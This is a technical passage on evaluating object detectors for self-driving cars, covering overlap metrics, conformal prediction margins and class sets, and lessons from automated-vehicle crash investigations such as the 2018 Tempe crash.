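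If a car's rear bumper is 10 m ahead and the predicted box is 0.5 m too far away, ADR is about 0.95. The image of the box shrinks by the same factor in width and height, so IoGT is about 0.91 and USC is 0.86. If the box is 0.5 m too near, USC is 1. USC depends on the size of the error relative to the distance, so at 40 m a box 0.5 m too far away scores 0.96, although the half metre of car it leaves uncovered is just as much of an obstacle.

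USC sets no limit on how cautious a detector can be. Liao and colleagues point out that a detector would satisfy USC by placing every box directly in front of the vehicle, which could then never move, so they use it alongside accuracy metrics. USC also applies to only one frame at a time, so the vehicle can still collide if a tracker computes the wrong speed from a series of acceptable boxes.

The same group proposed a compromise that limits excess size as well. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, give each point of the labelled box the weight

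ω = (distance to the centre of G / distance to the point)^α,

so that points nearer the ego vehicle count for more. The exponent α sets how much more, and α = 0 gives the ordinary IoU. Writing |·|_ω for weighted area, the measure is

EC-IoU(P, G) = |P ∩ G|_ω / (|G|_ω + |P| − |P ∩ G|).

If we set α = 2 and treat the car as a line along the direction of travel, the box that is too far away has an EC-IoU of 0.76 and the one that is too near has 0.83. The difference shrinks with distance. With the bumper at 50 m, the values are 0.79 and 0.81, and Liao and colleagues prove that all the weights approach 1 as the object recedes. They intend this, since near objects need more care. But a vehicle at 30 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 90 m to stop, so EC-IoU is almost the same as IoU at the range where the vehicle must decide.

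A box that falls short on the near side gets a lower score but can still pass. For the car at 10 m, a minimum score of 0.7 allows a shortfall of 1.03 m, compared with 1.35 m for the same minimum IoU. For the truck, it allows 2.3 m at 10 m, compared with 4.8 m for IoU, and 3.9 m at 50 m. The table compares the measures for the car at 10 m.

| Measure | Box 0.5 m too far | Box 0.5 m too near | Errors that a good value still allows |
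|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.80 | 0.80 | A missing strip of up to L(1 − t) on any side |
| IoGT, from above | 0.89 | 0.89 | The same strip, and boxes of any excess size |
| SDE, longitudinal, signed | −0.50 m | +0.50 m | Wrong width or length behind the nearest point |
| USC, graded | 0.86 | 1.00 | Boxes far too large or too near, and shortfalls that are small relative to the distance |
| EC-IoU, α = 2 | 0.76 | 0.83 | A shorter missing strip, and nearly the same one as IoU at long range |

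### Evidence from simulated and recorded driving

In 2024, Liao and colleagues tested which of these measures best predicts collisions in a closed-loop simulation, where the vehicle acts on its own detections. In the Prescan simulator, a car drove itself to a parking space while a pedestrian crossed its path. The car braked fully whenever the detector reported an object within braking range. The researchers varied the pedestrian, the timing and the lighting, and ran 100 simulations with each of 12 camera-based detectors. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents the results again as its evidence that USC is relevant to safety.

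The absolute correlation with the collision rate was 0.699 for average precision, 0.806 for the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), 0.814 for USC averaged over the object classes, and 0.925 for the mean of USC and NDS. NDS matches boxes by the distance between their centres and adds terms for errors in position, size, heading and speed.

USC on its own was therefore hardly better than NDS. The combination did best. Liao and colleagues explain that USC describes only predictions that have a matching object, and in some simulations the detector did not find the pedestrian at all. The sample is small, and ten of the 12 detectors were fine-tuned versions of existing ones. Even if all 12 were unrelated, a standard 95% interval would run from about 0.75 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.925, and from 0.43 to 0.94 for the correlation of 0.806.

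In the 2026 paper, Liao and colleagues also trained SparseDrive, a network that plans a path from sensor data, with an extra loss term based on EC-IoU, and evaluated the plans on recorded scenes from nuScenes. Over ten training runs, the average collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.086% with α = 2 and to 0.078% with α = 4, even though ordinary IoU also fell slightly, from 43.97% to 43.67% and 43.51%. The result supports the idea that the position of an error matters more than its area. It is weaker evidence than a closed-loop test, because recorded traffic cannot react to the planned path.

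Liao and colleagues also found a systematic near-side shortfall in a system that combines the vehicle's sensors with roadside ones. Adding roadside lidar raised average precision from 57.0% to 67.5% when measured by IoU from the ego vehicle's viewpoint, but only from 55.1% to 55.8% when measured by EC-IoU. They attribute the smaller gain to boxes that lie slightly too far from the vehicle. A roadside sensor often captures a different side of the object, and most of the gain under IoU came from boxes that were no better on the side facing the vehicle.

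There is good evidence, however, that ordinary overlap metrics are useful for ranking detectors. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) ran 16 lidar detectors in the same driving system, each over 36 routes of about 1.5 km in dense simulated traffic. Average precision at an IoU of 0.7 had a correlation of 0.903 with the number of collisions, almost the same as the 0.907 for NDS. Weighting objects by the inverse of their distance raised the correlation for average precision to 0.955. Metrics that compared the planner's path with and without perception errors had lower correlations, at 0.770 and 0.653.

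The 16 detectors were eight designs, each taken halfway through training and again at the end. Further training presumably reduces missed objects, near-side errors and far-side errors together, so almost any reasonable metric would correlate with collisions across such a group. Schreier and colleagues suspect that many of the collisions happened because the system missed a road user directly ahead. Their result is a good reason to prefer a detector with higher average precision. But a conformal guarantee is a claim about individual boxes, and their result does not tighten the limit of L(1 − t) on what an individual box can leave out.

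### Near-side shortfall as a conformal score

The signed form of SDE suggests a score that measures the dangerous error directly. Deng and colleagues use SDE to evaluate detectors and not to calibrate them, so what follows is a construction and not their method. Let d be the distance from the ego vehicle to the near face of the labelled box, measured along its path, and d̂ the distance to the near face of the predicted box. The score is

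s = d̂ − d,

which is positive when the object is nearer than predicted. After calibration gives the threshold q, the planner moves the near face to d̂ − q. The guarantee is then

P(d ≥ d̂ − q) ≥ 1 − α.

The truck with 4.8 m missing from its box now scores 4.8, and the car whose box is 0.5 m too near scores −0.5, so the more dangerous error gets the higher score. As with the pixel margins, a negative q should be set to zero.

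The score is in metres, so it can be added to the planner's own clearance. If the 90th smallest of 99 calibration scores is 0.40 m and the planner stops 2 m short of the adjusted face, it stops at least 2 m from the labelled rear for at least 90% of vehicles. It reaches the labelled rear only if the shortfall exceeds 2.40 m. An IoU threshold can't be converted to a distance like this without knowing the object's length.

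Ranking detectors by this score can reverse their ranking by IoU. Suppose detector A always makes the box of a 4.5 m car 0.5 m too long at the near end. Its IoU is always 0.90, and it needs no margin. Detector B returns a perfect box for 84 of the 99 calibration cars but leaves out 0.9 m at the near end for the other 15. Its mean IoU is 0.97, but its 90th smallest score is 0.9 m, so it needs a 0.9 m margin. The rankings differ because mean IoU is a poor guide to the worst tenth of the errors, and because A's errors lower its IoU even though they are all on the safe side.

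The threshold q does not limit how bad the remaining 10% of cases are. Conformal risk control can limit them on average. The loss could be the part of the shortfall that a margin of λ metres leaves uncovered, capped at 2 m. To keep the average loss at or below 0.05 m with 99 calibration examples, the losses on those examples may total at most 100 × 0.05 − 2 = 3 m. Two trucks with 1.5 m each still uncovered would reach that limit.

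A vehicle that passes an object also needs a lateral score, and taking the larger of the two shortfalls gives a single margin for both directions. The designer has to fix the path along which to measure them, and Deng and colleagues use the path that the recorded vehicle drove. If the deployed planner chooses other paths, for example by passing parked cars more closely, the vehicle's sensors will capture other faces of the objects, and the calibration scores may no longer be exchangeable with the new ones. The score also requires a predicted box, so a truck that the detector missed entirely has no shortfall to calibrate.

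## Which objects does the guarantee count?

Every score so far compares a labelled box with a predicted one, so the designer needs a matching rule to decide which predicted box, if any, belongs to each labelled object. The guarantee does not apply to objects without a match.

### Guarantees for matched pairs

*Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) uses a greedy rule. For each labelled signal, it goes through the predicted boxes that have no partner yet, from the most to the least confident, and accepts the first whose IoU with the label is above a threshold. Another common choice is the Hungarian algorithm, which picks all the pairs in an image together so that their total mismatch is as small as possible. With either rule, the box-by-box guarantee is conditional on a match:

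P(label covered | label matched) ≥ 1 − α.

If a detector finds 70% of the pedestrians and the enlarged boxes cover 90% of those, they cover 63% of all pedestrians.

Missing more objects can even improve the box-by-box result. Suppose a calibration set has 100 pedestrians. For 70 of them the predicted box is less than 5 pixels short of the label, for 20 blurred ones it is 20 pixels short, and for the last 10 there is no box. With α = 0.1, the rule takes the 82nd smallest of the 90 scores, so the margin is 20 pixels and the boxes cover all 90. If the designer then raises the detector's confidence threshold and the 20 blurred pedestrians lose their boxes, the rule takes the 64th smallest of 70 scores. The margin improves to less than 5 pixels, but the boxes now cover only about 64 of the 100 pedestrians.

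A stricter matching rule can also remove large errors from the calibration scores. A predicted box that covers only the left half of a pedestrian has an IoU of 0.5 with the labelled box. At a matching threshold of 0.3, the two boxes match and calibration includes the large error, but at 0.6 the pedestrian counts as missed and the error is left out.

In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) calibrate boxes around airport runways on matched pairs of predictions and labels. They then evaluate the boxes with a stricter version of average precision, which counts a detection as correct only if it overlaps the label enough and contains all of it. Missed runways lower this score, so it reflects some of what the guarantee leaves out, but it is a measurement on test data and not a bound.

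### Losses for a whole image

The alternative is to treat the image, with all its labelled objects, as the unit of the guarantee. Let G₁, …, Gₙ be the labelled boxes in an image, and let U(λ) be the union of the predicted boxes after each is expanded by a margin of λ. In their 2023 railway study, Andéol and colleagues compare three ways to measure the error.

- **Required share:** the loss is 0 if U(λ) contains at least 75% of the labelled boxes, and 1 otherwise. De Grancey and colleagues introduced this criterion, and the railway study calls it "Hausdorff" after a measure of distance between shapes.
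- **Box-wise recall:** L_box(λ) = (number of boxes Gₖ not fully inside U(λ)) / n.
- **Pixel-wise recall:** L_pix(λ) = 1 − (1/n) Σₖ |Gₖ ∩ U(λ)| / |Gₖ|.

If a tenth of a box's area falls outside U(λ), box-wise recall counts the whole box as missed, while pixel-wise recall counts only that tenth. With α = 0.1, the required share guarantees that in at least 90% of images, the enlarged boxes contain at least 75% of the labelled ones. The recall losses bound only an average, so several good images can offset a very bad one.

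All three losses are 1 when an image has labelled objects and no predicted boxes, so missed objects now count. All three are 0 when an image has no labelled objects, which makes the target easier to meet. If a fifth of the images are empty, an average loss of 10% over all images allows an average of 12.5% on the rest.

### The railway-signal experiment

The dataset had 3,414 images of 1280 × 720 pixels with 3,508 labelled signals. Andéol and colleagues tested YOLOv5m (a fast single-stage detector), DETR-ResNet50 (which uses a transformer network) and DiffusionDet (which refines random boxes step by step). They tested versions of all three pretrained on other data, using 1,914 images for calibration and 1,500 for testing. They also fine-tuned YOLOv5m and DETR-ResNet50 on 1,414 of the railway images, leaving 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. They set α to 0.1, discarded predictions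 with confidence below 0.3, and required an IoU of 0.3 for a match in the box-by-box tests.

The table shows the average stretch, the square root of the enlarged area divided by the original area. A stretch of 2 means the sides are roughly twice as long. All the margins are additive, and the box-by-box column uses the max-additive score.

| Detector | Average precision | Box by box | Required share | Box recall | Pixel recall |
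|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m, pretrained | 0.23 | 1.35 | none works | none works | none works |
| DETR, pretrained | 0.29 | 1.81 | none works | none works | none works |
| DiffusionDet, pretrained | 0.45 | 1.53 | 9.83 | 3.22 | 1.56 |
| YOLOv5m, fine-tuned | 0.36 | 1.33 | 25.96 | 13.06 | 12.25 |
| DETR, fine-tuned | 0.42 | 1.61 | 7.74 | 3.36 | 2.16 |

Fine-tuned YOLOv5m needed the least enlargement when calibrated box by box and by far the most when calibrated image by image. Andéol and colleagues explain that it returned very few boxes, but accurate ones. The box-by-box method used only the signals the model detected for calibration. The image-level methods also had to account for the signals it missed, which they could do only by enlarging the returned boxes until they reached those signals. At a stretch of 25.96, a box of 20 × 40 pixels grows to more than half the area of the image,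 which is useless for locating a signal.

Switching from box recall to pixel recall helped DiffusionDet a great deal but barely helped fine-tuned YOLOv5m. This fits the same explanation. Pixel recall gives only a small loss when a box is slightly too small, but a signal far from any predicted box has a loss of 1 under both measures.

The two pretrained detectors have no result because they returned no box on too many images. The losses on the 1,914 calibration images may total at most 1,915 × 0.1 − 1 = 190.5. An image with a signal but no box adds 1 however large the margin, so 191 such images make the target unattainable. If the detector instead returns one false box on an image with a signal, the loss can always reach 0, because a large enough margin can expand that box to fill the image.

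### One missed object in twenty

Suppose an image shows 20 people at a crossing. The enlarged boxes completely contain 19 of them, and the detector misses the twentieth. Box-wise and pixel-wise recall both weight each person equally, so both give a loss of 1/20 = 0.05. An average loss of 0.05 meets a 5% target, so a vehicle could miss one person in every such image and stay within the guarantee. (With 2,500 calibration images, the correction for the unseen example lowers the permitted average slightly, to 0.0496.) Under the required share of 75%, the detector could miss five of the 20 people and the loss would be 0.

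The choice of unit also changes how much each missed object counts. Hulsman, Comte and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, give an example in which a detector finds 9 of 10 nodules in one lung scan and 1 of 2 in another. Its sensitivity is 10/12, or 83%, over all nodules, but (90% + 50%)/2 = 70% when averaged by scan. They prefer the average by scan because a count over all nodules can hide poor results for patients who have only a few. For driving, averaging by image has a drawback. Missing the only pedestrian on a street gives a loss of 1, while missing one person in a crowd of 20 gives a loss of 0.05, although the collision would be just as serious.

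Andéol and colleagues (2025) mention a stricter option, taking the largest loss in the image instead of the average. If each object counts as either covered or missed, this guarantees that at least 1 − α of images have every labelled object covered. *LFA* (2026) applies the same principle to train a monitor for driving detectors. It marks a frame as an error if any labelled object lacks a detection of the same class with an IoU of at least 0.5, because averages can mask single missed objects. The standard is hard to meet in crowded scenes. If a detector covers each of 20 people with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it covers all of them in only 36% of images. To reach 90%, it would need to cover each person with probability of about 0.995.

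The guarantee also excludes objects whose labels are filtered out before calibration. In an experiment on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) keeps only pedestrians, vehicles and traffic facilities whose labelled box fills at least 0.1% of the image. In a 1280 × 720 image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall falls below that limit beyond about 30 m. A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop, so a driving system calibrated with this filter would have no guarantee for pedestrians at the distance where it must start braking. None of these losses include objects that the annotators never labelled.

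### Calibrating the confidence threshold first

No margin can make up for a missing box, but a lower confidence threshold often can, because the detector may have found the object and then discarded it as too uncertain. The 2025 method of Andéol and colleagues, sequential conformal risk control (SeqCRC), therefore calibrates the threshold before the margin. It keeps every prediction with a confidence of at least 1 − λ and raises λ until a loss based on the number of boxes is small enough. With m boxes kept and n labelled objects, the milder version of this loss is

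L_count(λ) = max(0, n − m) / n,

and the stricter version is 1 whenever m is smaller than n. Calibration then computes the margin, and separately a set of possible classes, for the boxes that remain.

Using the same calibration images for both steps could break the guarantee, because the margin depends on a threshold already tuned to those images. Andéol and colleagues solve this with two thresholds. The deployed threshold includes the usual allowance for a worst-case new image. The other, used only to calibrate the margin, omits this allowance and so keeps the same number of boxes or fewer. They therefore calibrate the margin under slightly harder conditions than the system will face. The proof also requires the target for the margin to exceed the target for the threshold by at least 1/(n+1), where n is now the number of calibration images.

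The experiment used 5,000 COCO images, half for calibration and half for testing, with targets of 2% for the threshold loss and 5% each for location and class. With DETR-50, the method kept 26.4 boxes per image under the stricter count and 18.9 under the milder one. The mean stretch was 1.626 for a required share of boxes, 1.578 for box-wise recall and 1.056 for pixel-wise recall. Each figure comes from the best combination of the remaining settings, and many other combinations gave boxes as large as the image.

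The small margin in the pixel-wise result means that calibration changed the boxes little. With a 10% target, the stretch was 1.000 because the original boxes already covered enough of the labelled area on average. The vehicle would therefore steer by almost exactly the same boxes as before, and any object they missed would still be missing.

The count losses ignore where the boxes are. If an image shows three pedestrians and the detector returns three boxes around shop signs, the loss is 0. Andéol and colleagues found that the most confident boxes usually lay close to real objects, so they saw no need to check location in this step. They warn that other models and datasets may differ, and they describe losses that check location but did not generally test them. The second step accounts for the missed pedestrians, but it does so by enlarging the boxes around the signs.

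Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, reran part of the benchmark and found a probable software fault in the results for another detector, YOLOv8x. The original paper reported that YOLOv8x kept fewer boxes than DETR but needed much larger margins. In one typical configuration, the stretch was 4.54 in the original and 1.24 in the rerun. The published code appears to misplace boxes when it processes several images at once, because it does not remove the padding added to make the images the same size. The stretch rose to 4.70 when Taylor and colleagues processed eight images at a time. They ran this check on only 300 calibration and 300 test images, but it makes it doubtful that the two detectors really differ. The fault did not show in the coverage figures because calibration widened the misplaced boxes until coverage met the target.

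### The cost in false alarms

A lower threshold keeps more real objects but also more false alarms, which SeqCRC does not limit. Taylor and colleagues measured this increase in false alarms for YOLOv8x in bad weather. Their loss does check location, because it is the share of labelled objects in an image with no matching detection above the threshold. They allowed an average loss of 20%.

On DAWN, a set of real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, a single threshold for all conditions missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Using a separate threshold for each kind of weather lowered the miss rates to between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On the BDD100K dashcam images, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Calibrating on night images brought the miss rate back to the 20% target but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, and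 a planner that had to avoid 117 false objects could hardly move.

Lowering the threshold also has a limit. Between 11% and 18% of the objects had no matching detection even at a confidence of 0.001, so a 10% target for missed objects would have been impossible however many false alarms were allowed. Detecting those objects requires a better detector or another sensor.

The consequences of a gap in the guarantee depend on who uses the boxes. On the lung scans, Hulsman and colleagues reached a sensitivity of 91% with 2.25 false alarms per scan, for nodules that at least three radiologists had marked. They calibrated the number of boxes but not their size, because a radiologist will examine and measure each candidate anyway. No one checks the boxes this way before a planner uses them.

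False alarms are difficult to include in the loss because conformal risk control needs a loss that never rises as the prediction set grows. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) tries a loss on COCO that combines missed objects with a penalty for keeping many boxes. The exact guarantee for its adjusted procedure needs a stronger condition than the experiment could confirm, so the paper presents the result only as empirical evidence.

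### Objects covered by another object's box

The image-level losses in the railway study count an object as covered whether one large box covers it or hundreds of tiny boxes fill the same area. This is reasonable for a planner that only avoids occupied space, as are the merged boxes that Bansal and colleagues accept.

Counting an object as covered because other objects' boxes contain it is less reasonable for a planner that also predicts how objects will move. Suppose a pedestrian stands in a 1 m gap between two parked cars, and the detector finds only the cars. Adding a 0.5 m margin to each end of the car boxes closes the gap, so the two boxes together contain the pedestrian and the loss is 0. The planner keeps out of the gap but treats it as part of two parked cars. The vehicle therefore passes at its usual clearance of 0.50 m without slowing down, and hits the pedestrian, who steps out.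 The collision happens despite coverage, even though the guarantee was designed to count missed objects.

SeqCRC pairs every labelled object with the nearest predicted box, and several objects may share the same box. Andéol and colleagues compared four distance measures for choosing that box. Their Hausdorff distance is the smallest margin that would make the predicted box contain the labelled box, the same formula as the max-additive score. The class distance is 1 minus the probability that the prediction gives to the labelled class. The third measure is a mixture that gives the class distance a weight of 0.25, and the fourth is generalised IoU, which extends IoU to boxes that do not touch. The table gives the best results for DETR with 5% targets for location and class.

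| Pairing distance | Mean stretch | Classes in the prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| Hausdorff | 1.056 | 44.3 |
| Class | 15.239 | 1.0 |
| Mixture | 1.396 | 8.7 |
| Generalised IoU | 29.148 | 46.8 |

The detector and images are the same throughout, so how far a box must stretch depends heavily on which label the rule assigns to it. Pairing by class may match a missed pedestrian on the left of the image with the box of a clearly visible pedestrian on the right, and the margin then has to cover the distance between them. If the rule uses Hausdorff distance instead, a missed pedestrian beside a bus is matched with the bus's box, which needs only a few more pixels to contain both. The class set for that box must then include "person" as well as "bus", which probably helps to explain why these sets held 44 classes on average.

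## Does the right class label capture what makes an object dangerous?

A list of 44 possible classes is too long to help a planner. Class sets are usually shorter when every object has its own box. Planners need these sets to predict movement, because a pedestrian at the kerb, unlike a pole, may step into the road.

### How conformal class sets work

For each detected object, the classifier gives every class y a probability p̂(y). Timans and colleagues use the score

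s = 1 − p̂(y),

where y is the labelled class, so a low probability for the right class means a high score. Calibration gives the threshold q, and the prediction set then contains every class with a probability of at least 1 − q.

Suppose a classifier assigns a roadside object probabilities of 0.50 for pedestrian, 0.30 for pole, 0.15 for cyclist and 0.05 for car. With q = 0.80, a class needs a probability of at least 0.20 to be included, so the set is {pedestrian, pole}. With q = 0.40, the minimum is 0.60, so the set is empty. A set can be empty when the classifier is good enough to meet its coverage target on the clear cases alone. A planner should treat an empty set as an object of unknown class rather than as free space.

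The other common version sorts the classes from most to least probable and includes them one by one until their total probability reaches a target. With a target of 90%, the totals for the roadside object are 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95, so the set is {pedestrian, pole, cyclist}. Timans and colleagues call this method "Naive" because it has the right coverage only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. Adaptive prediction sets (APS), the conformal form, use the running total as the score and take the target from calibration data. If the classifier is overconfident, the target might be 0.97 instead of 0.90, and the set for the roadside object would then also include "car". APS tends to spread coverage more evenly between clear and ambiguous objects than thresholded sets do, but its sets tend to be larger on average.

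### Average coverage and coverage for each class

In their basic form, both versions guarantee coverage only on average over all objects. If cyclists make up 2% of objects and their sets never contain "cyclist", while the sets for everything else are right 97% of the time, average coverage is

0.02 × 0 + 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.9506,

which meets a 95% target. Ordinary calibration can easily produce this result. With 999 calibration objects and α = 0.05, the rule takes the 950th smallest score. Suppose 20 of the objects are cyclists, and the classifier gives "cyclist" such low probabilities that they have the 20 highest scores. The threshold is then the 950th smallest of the other 979 scores. It covers 97.0% of the other objects and none of the cyclists.

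Class-conditional coverage rules this out by requiring

P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y) ≥ 1 − α for every class y.

To achieve class-conditional coverage, the designer computes a separate threshold for each class from the calibration objects of that class. Suppose the score is one minus the predicted probability, and the classifier typically gives real cyclists a probability of about 0.05. The cyclist threshold might then be 0.97, so "cyclist" enters every set in which its probability is at least 0.03. The drawback is that many sets for other objects will include "cyclist" too.

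Calibrating each class separately also takes more data. Timans and colleagues set α to 0.01 for class labels, which requires at least 99 calibration examples of each class. If 2% of the objects in a calibration set of 5,000 are cyclists, the threshold for "cyclist" is the largest of their 100 scores. If the model gave just one of them a near-zero probability of being a cyclist, perhaps because of a labelling mistake, "cyclist" would be in almost every set. A class with fewer than 99 examples has to be in every set.

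Even class-conditional coverage doesn't give the planner the probability it needs, because the planner receives the set, not the true class. If a street has 5,000 pedestrians and 200 poles, 99% coverage for pedestrians allows up to 50 of them to get a set without "pedestrian". If those 50 and all the poles get the set {pole}, a fifth of the objects with that set are pedestrians. The guarantee still holds, because it limits the share of pedestrians whose sets are wrong, not the share of {pole} sets that are wrong.

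### Box margins that depend on the class

Timans and colleagues compute a separate box margin for each class in object detection, so if the detector mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian, the cyclist's box gets the wrong margin. They developed class sets to solve this problem, as part of a two-step method.

1. Build a class set for the object with class-conditional thresholds, at a miscoverage level α_L of 0.01.
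2. For each coordinate of the box, look up the margin of every class in the set and use the largest.

Suppose the margins for the left edge are 6 pixels for pedestrians, 11 for cyclists and 35 for trucks. If the set is {pedestrian, cyclist}, the box gets an 11-pixel left margin even though "pedestrian" is the more probable class. If the set also contains "truck", the margin is 35 pixels.

When the set contains the true class, the margin is at least as large as the one that class requires. The final box can therefore fail only if the class set missed the true class or the error exceeded the margin for that class. With miscoverage levels of α_L for the class sets and α_B for the boxes, the chance of failure is at most α_L + α_B. For α_L = 0.01 and α_B = 0.1, this guarantees at least 89% coverage. Timans and colleagues give (1 − α_L)(1 − α_B) = 89.1%, arguing that the two steps are independent.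 Independence is doubtful, because they also found that misclassified objects tend to have more uncertain boxes, but the two figures differ by only a tenth of a percentage point.

They tested the method on COCO and two driving datasets, Cityscapes and BDD100k, for six classes: person, bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus and truck. The class sets averaged four classes or fewer, and coverage met the target for both labels and boxes. Including every class in every set also met both targets but made the boxes far too wide. Using only the most probable class consistently missed the label target and tended to miss the box target. The "Naive" sets missed the label target but met the box target with fairly tight margins, although they were more sensitive to inaccurate probabilities. The two-step boxes were often wider than necessary, because one unlikely class in the set can determine the margin.

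The method makes the box wide enough for any class in the set, but it does not specify which class the planner should use to predict movement. Suppose the set for a pedestrian is {pole, pedestrian} and "pole" is slightly more probable. If the planner uses the most probable class, it predicts that the object will stay still, and the vehicle passes without slowing down. A collision would then be a case of harm despite coverage, because the set contained the right label. To benefit from the set, the planner has to account for every class in it, which means slowing down for many real poles.

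### Some class errors cost more than others

The standard loss for class sets, which Andéol and colleagues use as their first example, is 1 if the set omits the labelled class and 0 otherwise. The loss is therefore 1 whether the set for a pedestrian contains only "pole" or the set for a car contains only "van". But a planner makes almost the same predictions for a car and a van, so the second error is nearly harmless.

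Conformal risk control allows a loss that reflects this difference. Let c(y, y′) be the cost of treating an object of class y as class y′, with c(y, y) = 0. One possible loss for a set S is

ℓ(y, S) = min of c(y, y′) over all classes y′ in S,

which is the cost of the least harmful class in the set. An empty set gets the maximum loss. Adding a class can only lower the minimum, so the loss never rises as the set grows and conformal risk control applies.

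For example, a designer might choose a loss of 1 for treating a pedestrian as a pole, 0.2 for treating a pedestrian as a cyclist, and 0.05 for treating a car as a van or a pole as a pedestrian. With 999 calibration objects and α = 0.002, the losses can add up to at most 1,000 × 0.002 − 1 = 1. This allows one pedestrian treated as a pole or 20 cars treated as vans. The standard loss would allow only one error of any kind, so the class sets for cars would have to be larger, with almost no gain in safety.

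This loss is appropriate only if the planner responds to whichever class in the set is the least harmful mistake. If the set for a pedestrian is {pole, cyclist}, a loss of 0.2 is right only if the planner prepares for a cyclist. The harm also depends on the situation, since treating a pedestrian as a pole does no harm if the pedestrian is behind a fence.

A simpler option is to give each class its own miscoverage level, which Timans and colleagues' method permits. The designer could choose 0.001 for pedestrians and 0.1 for vans, but the pedestrian level would require at least 999 calibration pedestrians. Per-class levels would also treat a pedestrian mistaken for a cyclist as seriously as one mistaken for a pole. Bansal and colleagues instead accepted any class as long as the box covered enough of the object. That makes sense when the vehicle is about to hit something and should brake whatever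 it is, but less sense a few seconds earlier, when the planner still has to predict where the object will go.

### The Tempe crash in 2018

All these methods assume that danger depends on an object's class. Official reports on collisions involving automated vehicles describe several cases in which another attribute mattered more. Nothing indicates that any of these vehicles used conformal prediction, so whether a class set would have helped can only be guessed.

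The best documented case is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. An SUV with an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s) at night when it hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The system had first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The table shows how its output changed.

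| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
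| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its recent positions and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was usually to continue along the lane. The system assigned no goal to objects in the class "other" and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using its earlier positions. As a result, the system never predicted that a person moving steadily across the road would keep crossing, even though it had several seconds of data on her.

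The system never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to where she crossed, because Uber's design did not consider pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A class set that always contained "pedestrian" might have changed the outcome, since the system could use measured velocity to predict a crossing for an object it continuously classified as a pedestrian. But the system would also have had to keep her earlier positions when the most probable class changed, and the planner would have had to prepare for the pedestrian's path even when "vehicle" or "bicycle" was more probable.

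The SUV had enough time to stop. The system limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of change to 5 m/s³. From 44.6 mph, stopping within those limits takes about 42 m, ignoring processing delays. The SUV was still about 48 m away when the system first classified the pedestrian as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact.

By the time the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid the collision within its limits. Because of concerns about false alarms, Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, and then to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. The operator was supposed to intervene, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. A better class label would have addressed only one of several causes. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's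 earlier positions when its class changes, which improves the predicted path even if the class is still wrong.

### Articulated and towed vehicles

In a 2023 crash in San Francisco, a Cruise vehicle probably classified a bus correctly but still predicted its movement wrongly. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, describes the collision on 23 March with an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible connection. The vehicle detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus slowed down. The software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving and that the rear section would follow it, so the vehicle braked too late and hit the back of the bus. Cruise recalled the software on 300 vehicles.

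The rear of the bus was visible and the driving system had already linked the two sections, so a class set that contained "bus", or even "articulated bus", would have made no difference. A simpler model that ignored the front section and used only the measured speed of the rear might have done better. The system relied too long on the front section, which its sensors could no longer detect, whereas the software at Tempe discarded earlier observations too readily.

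Waymo reported a similar error in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a Waymo vehicle hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle, partly in the next lane. The software had incorrectly predicted how the pickup would move. A second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup several minutes later, and nobody was injured in either collision. Correctly labelling the object as a pickup would not have helped, because that label does not show that another vehicle controlled its movement.

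The second collision also shows a limit of guarantees based on averages. Every vehicle in a fleet runs the same software, so an object that causes an error in one vehicle can cause the same error in the next. A 1% miscoverage rate for a single calibrated system doesn't mean that once the first vehicle has failed, the second has only a 1% chance of failing.

An unoccupied Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025 because its software wrongly predicted what the other driver would do. No one was injured. According to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), when a car creeps out of a driveway, the software can make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car will continue into the lane. If the car stops instead, a robotaxi travelling at more than 40 mph may be unable to avoid it. The class "car" is correct whether the vehicle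 stops or pulls out, so the class was not the problem. A useful prediction set would have contained both "continues" and "stops", and the planner would have needed a path that was safe in either case.

### How bad would a collision be?

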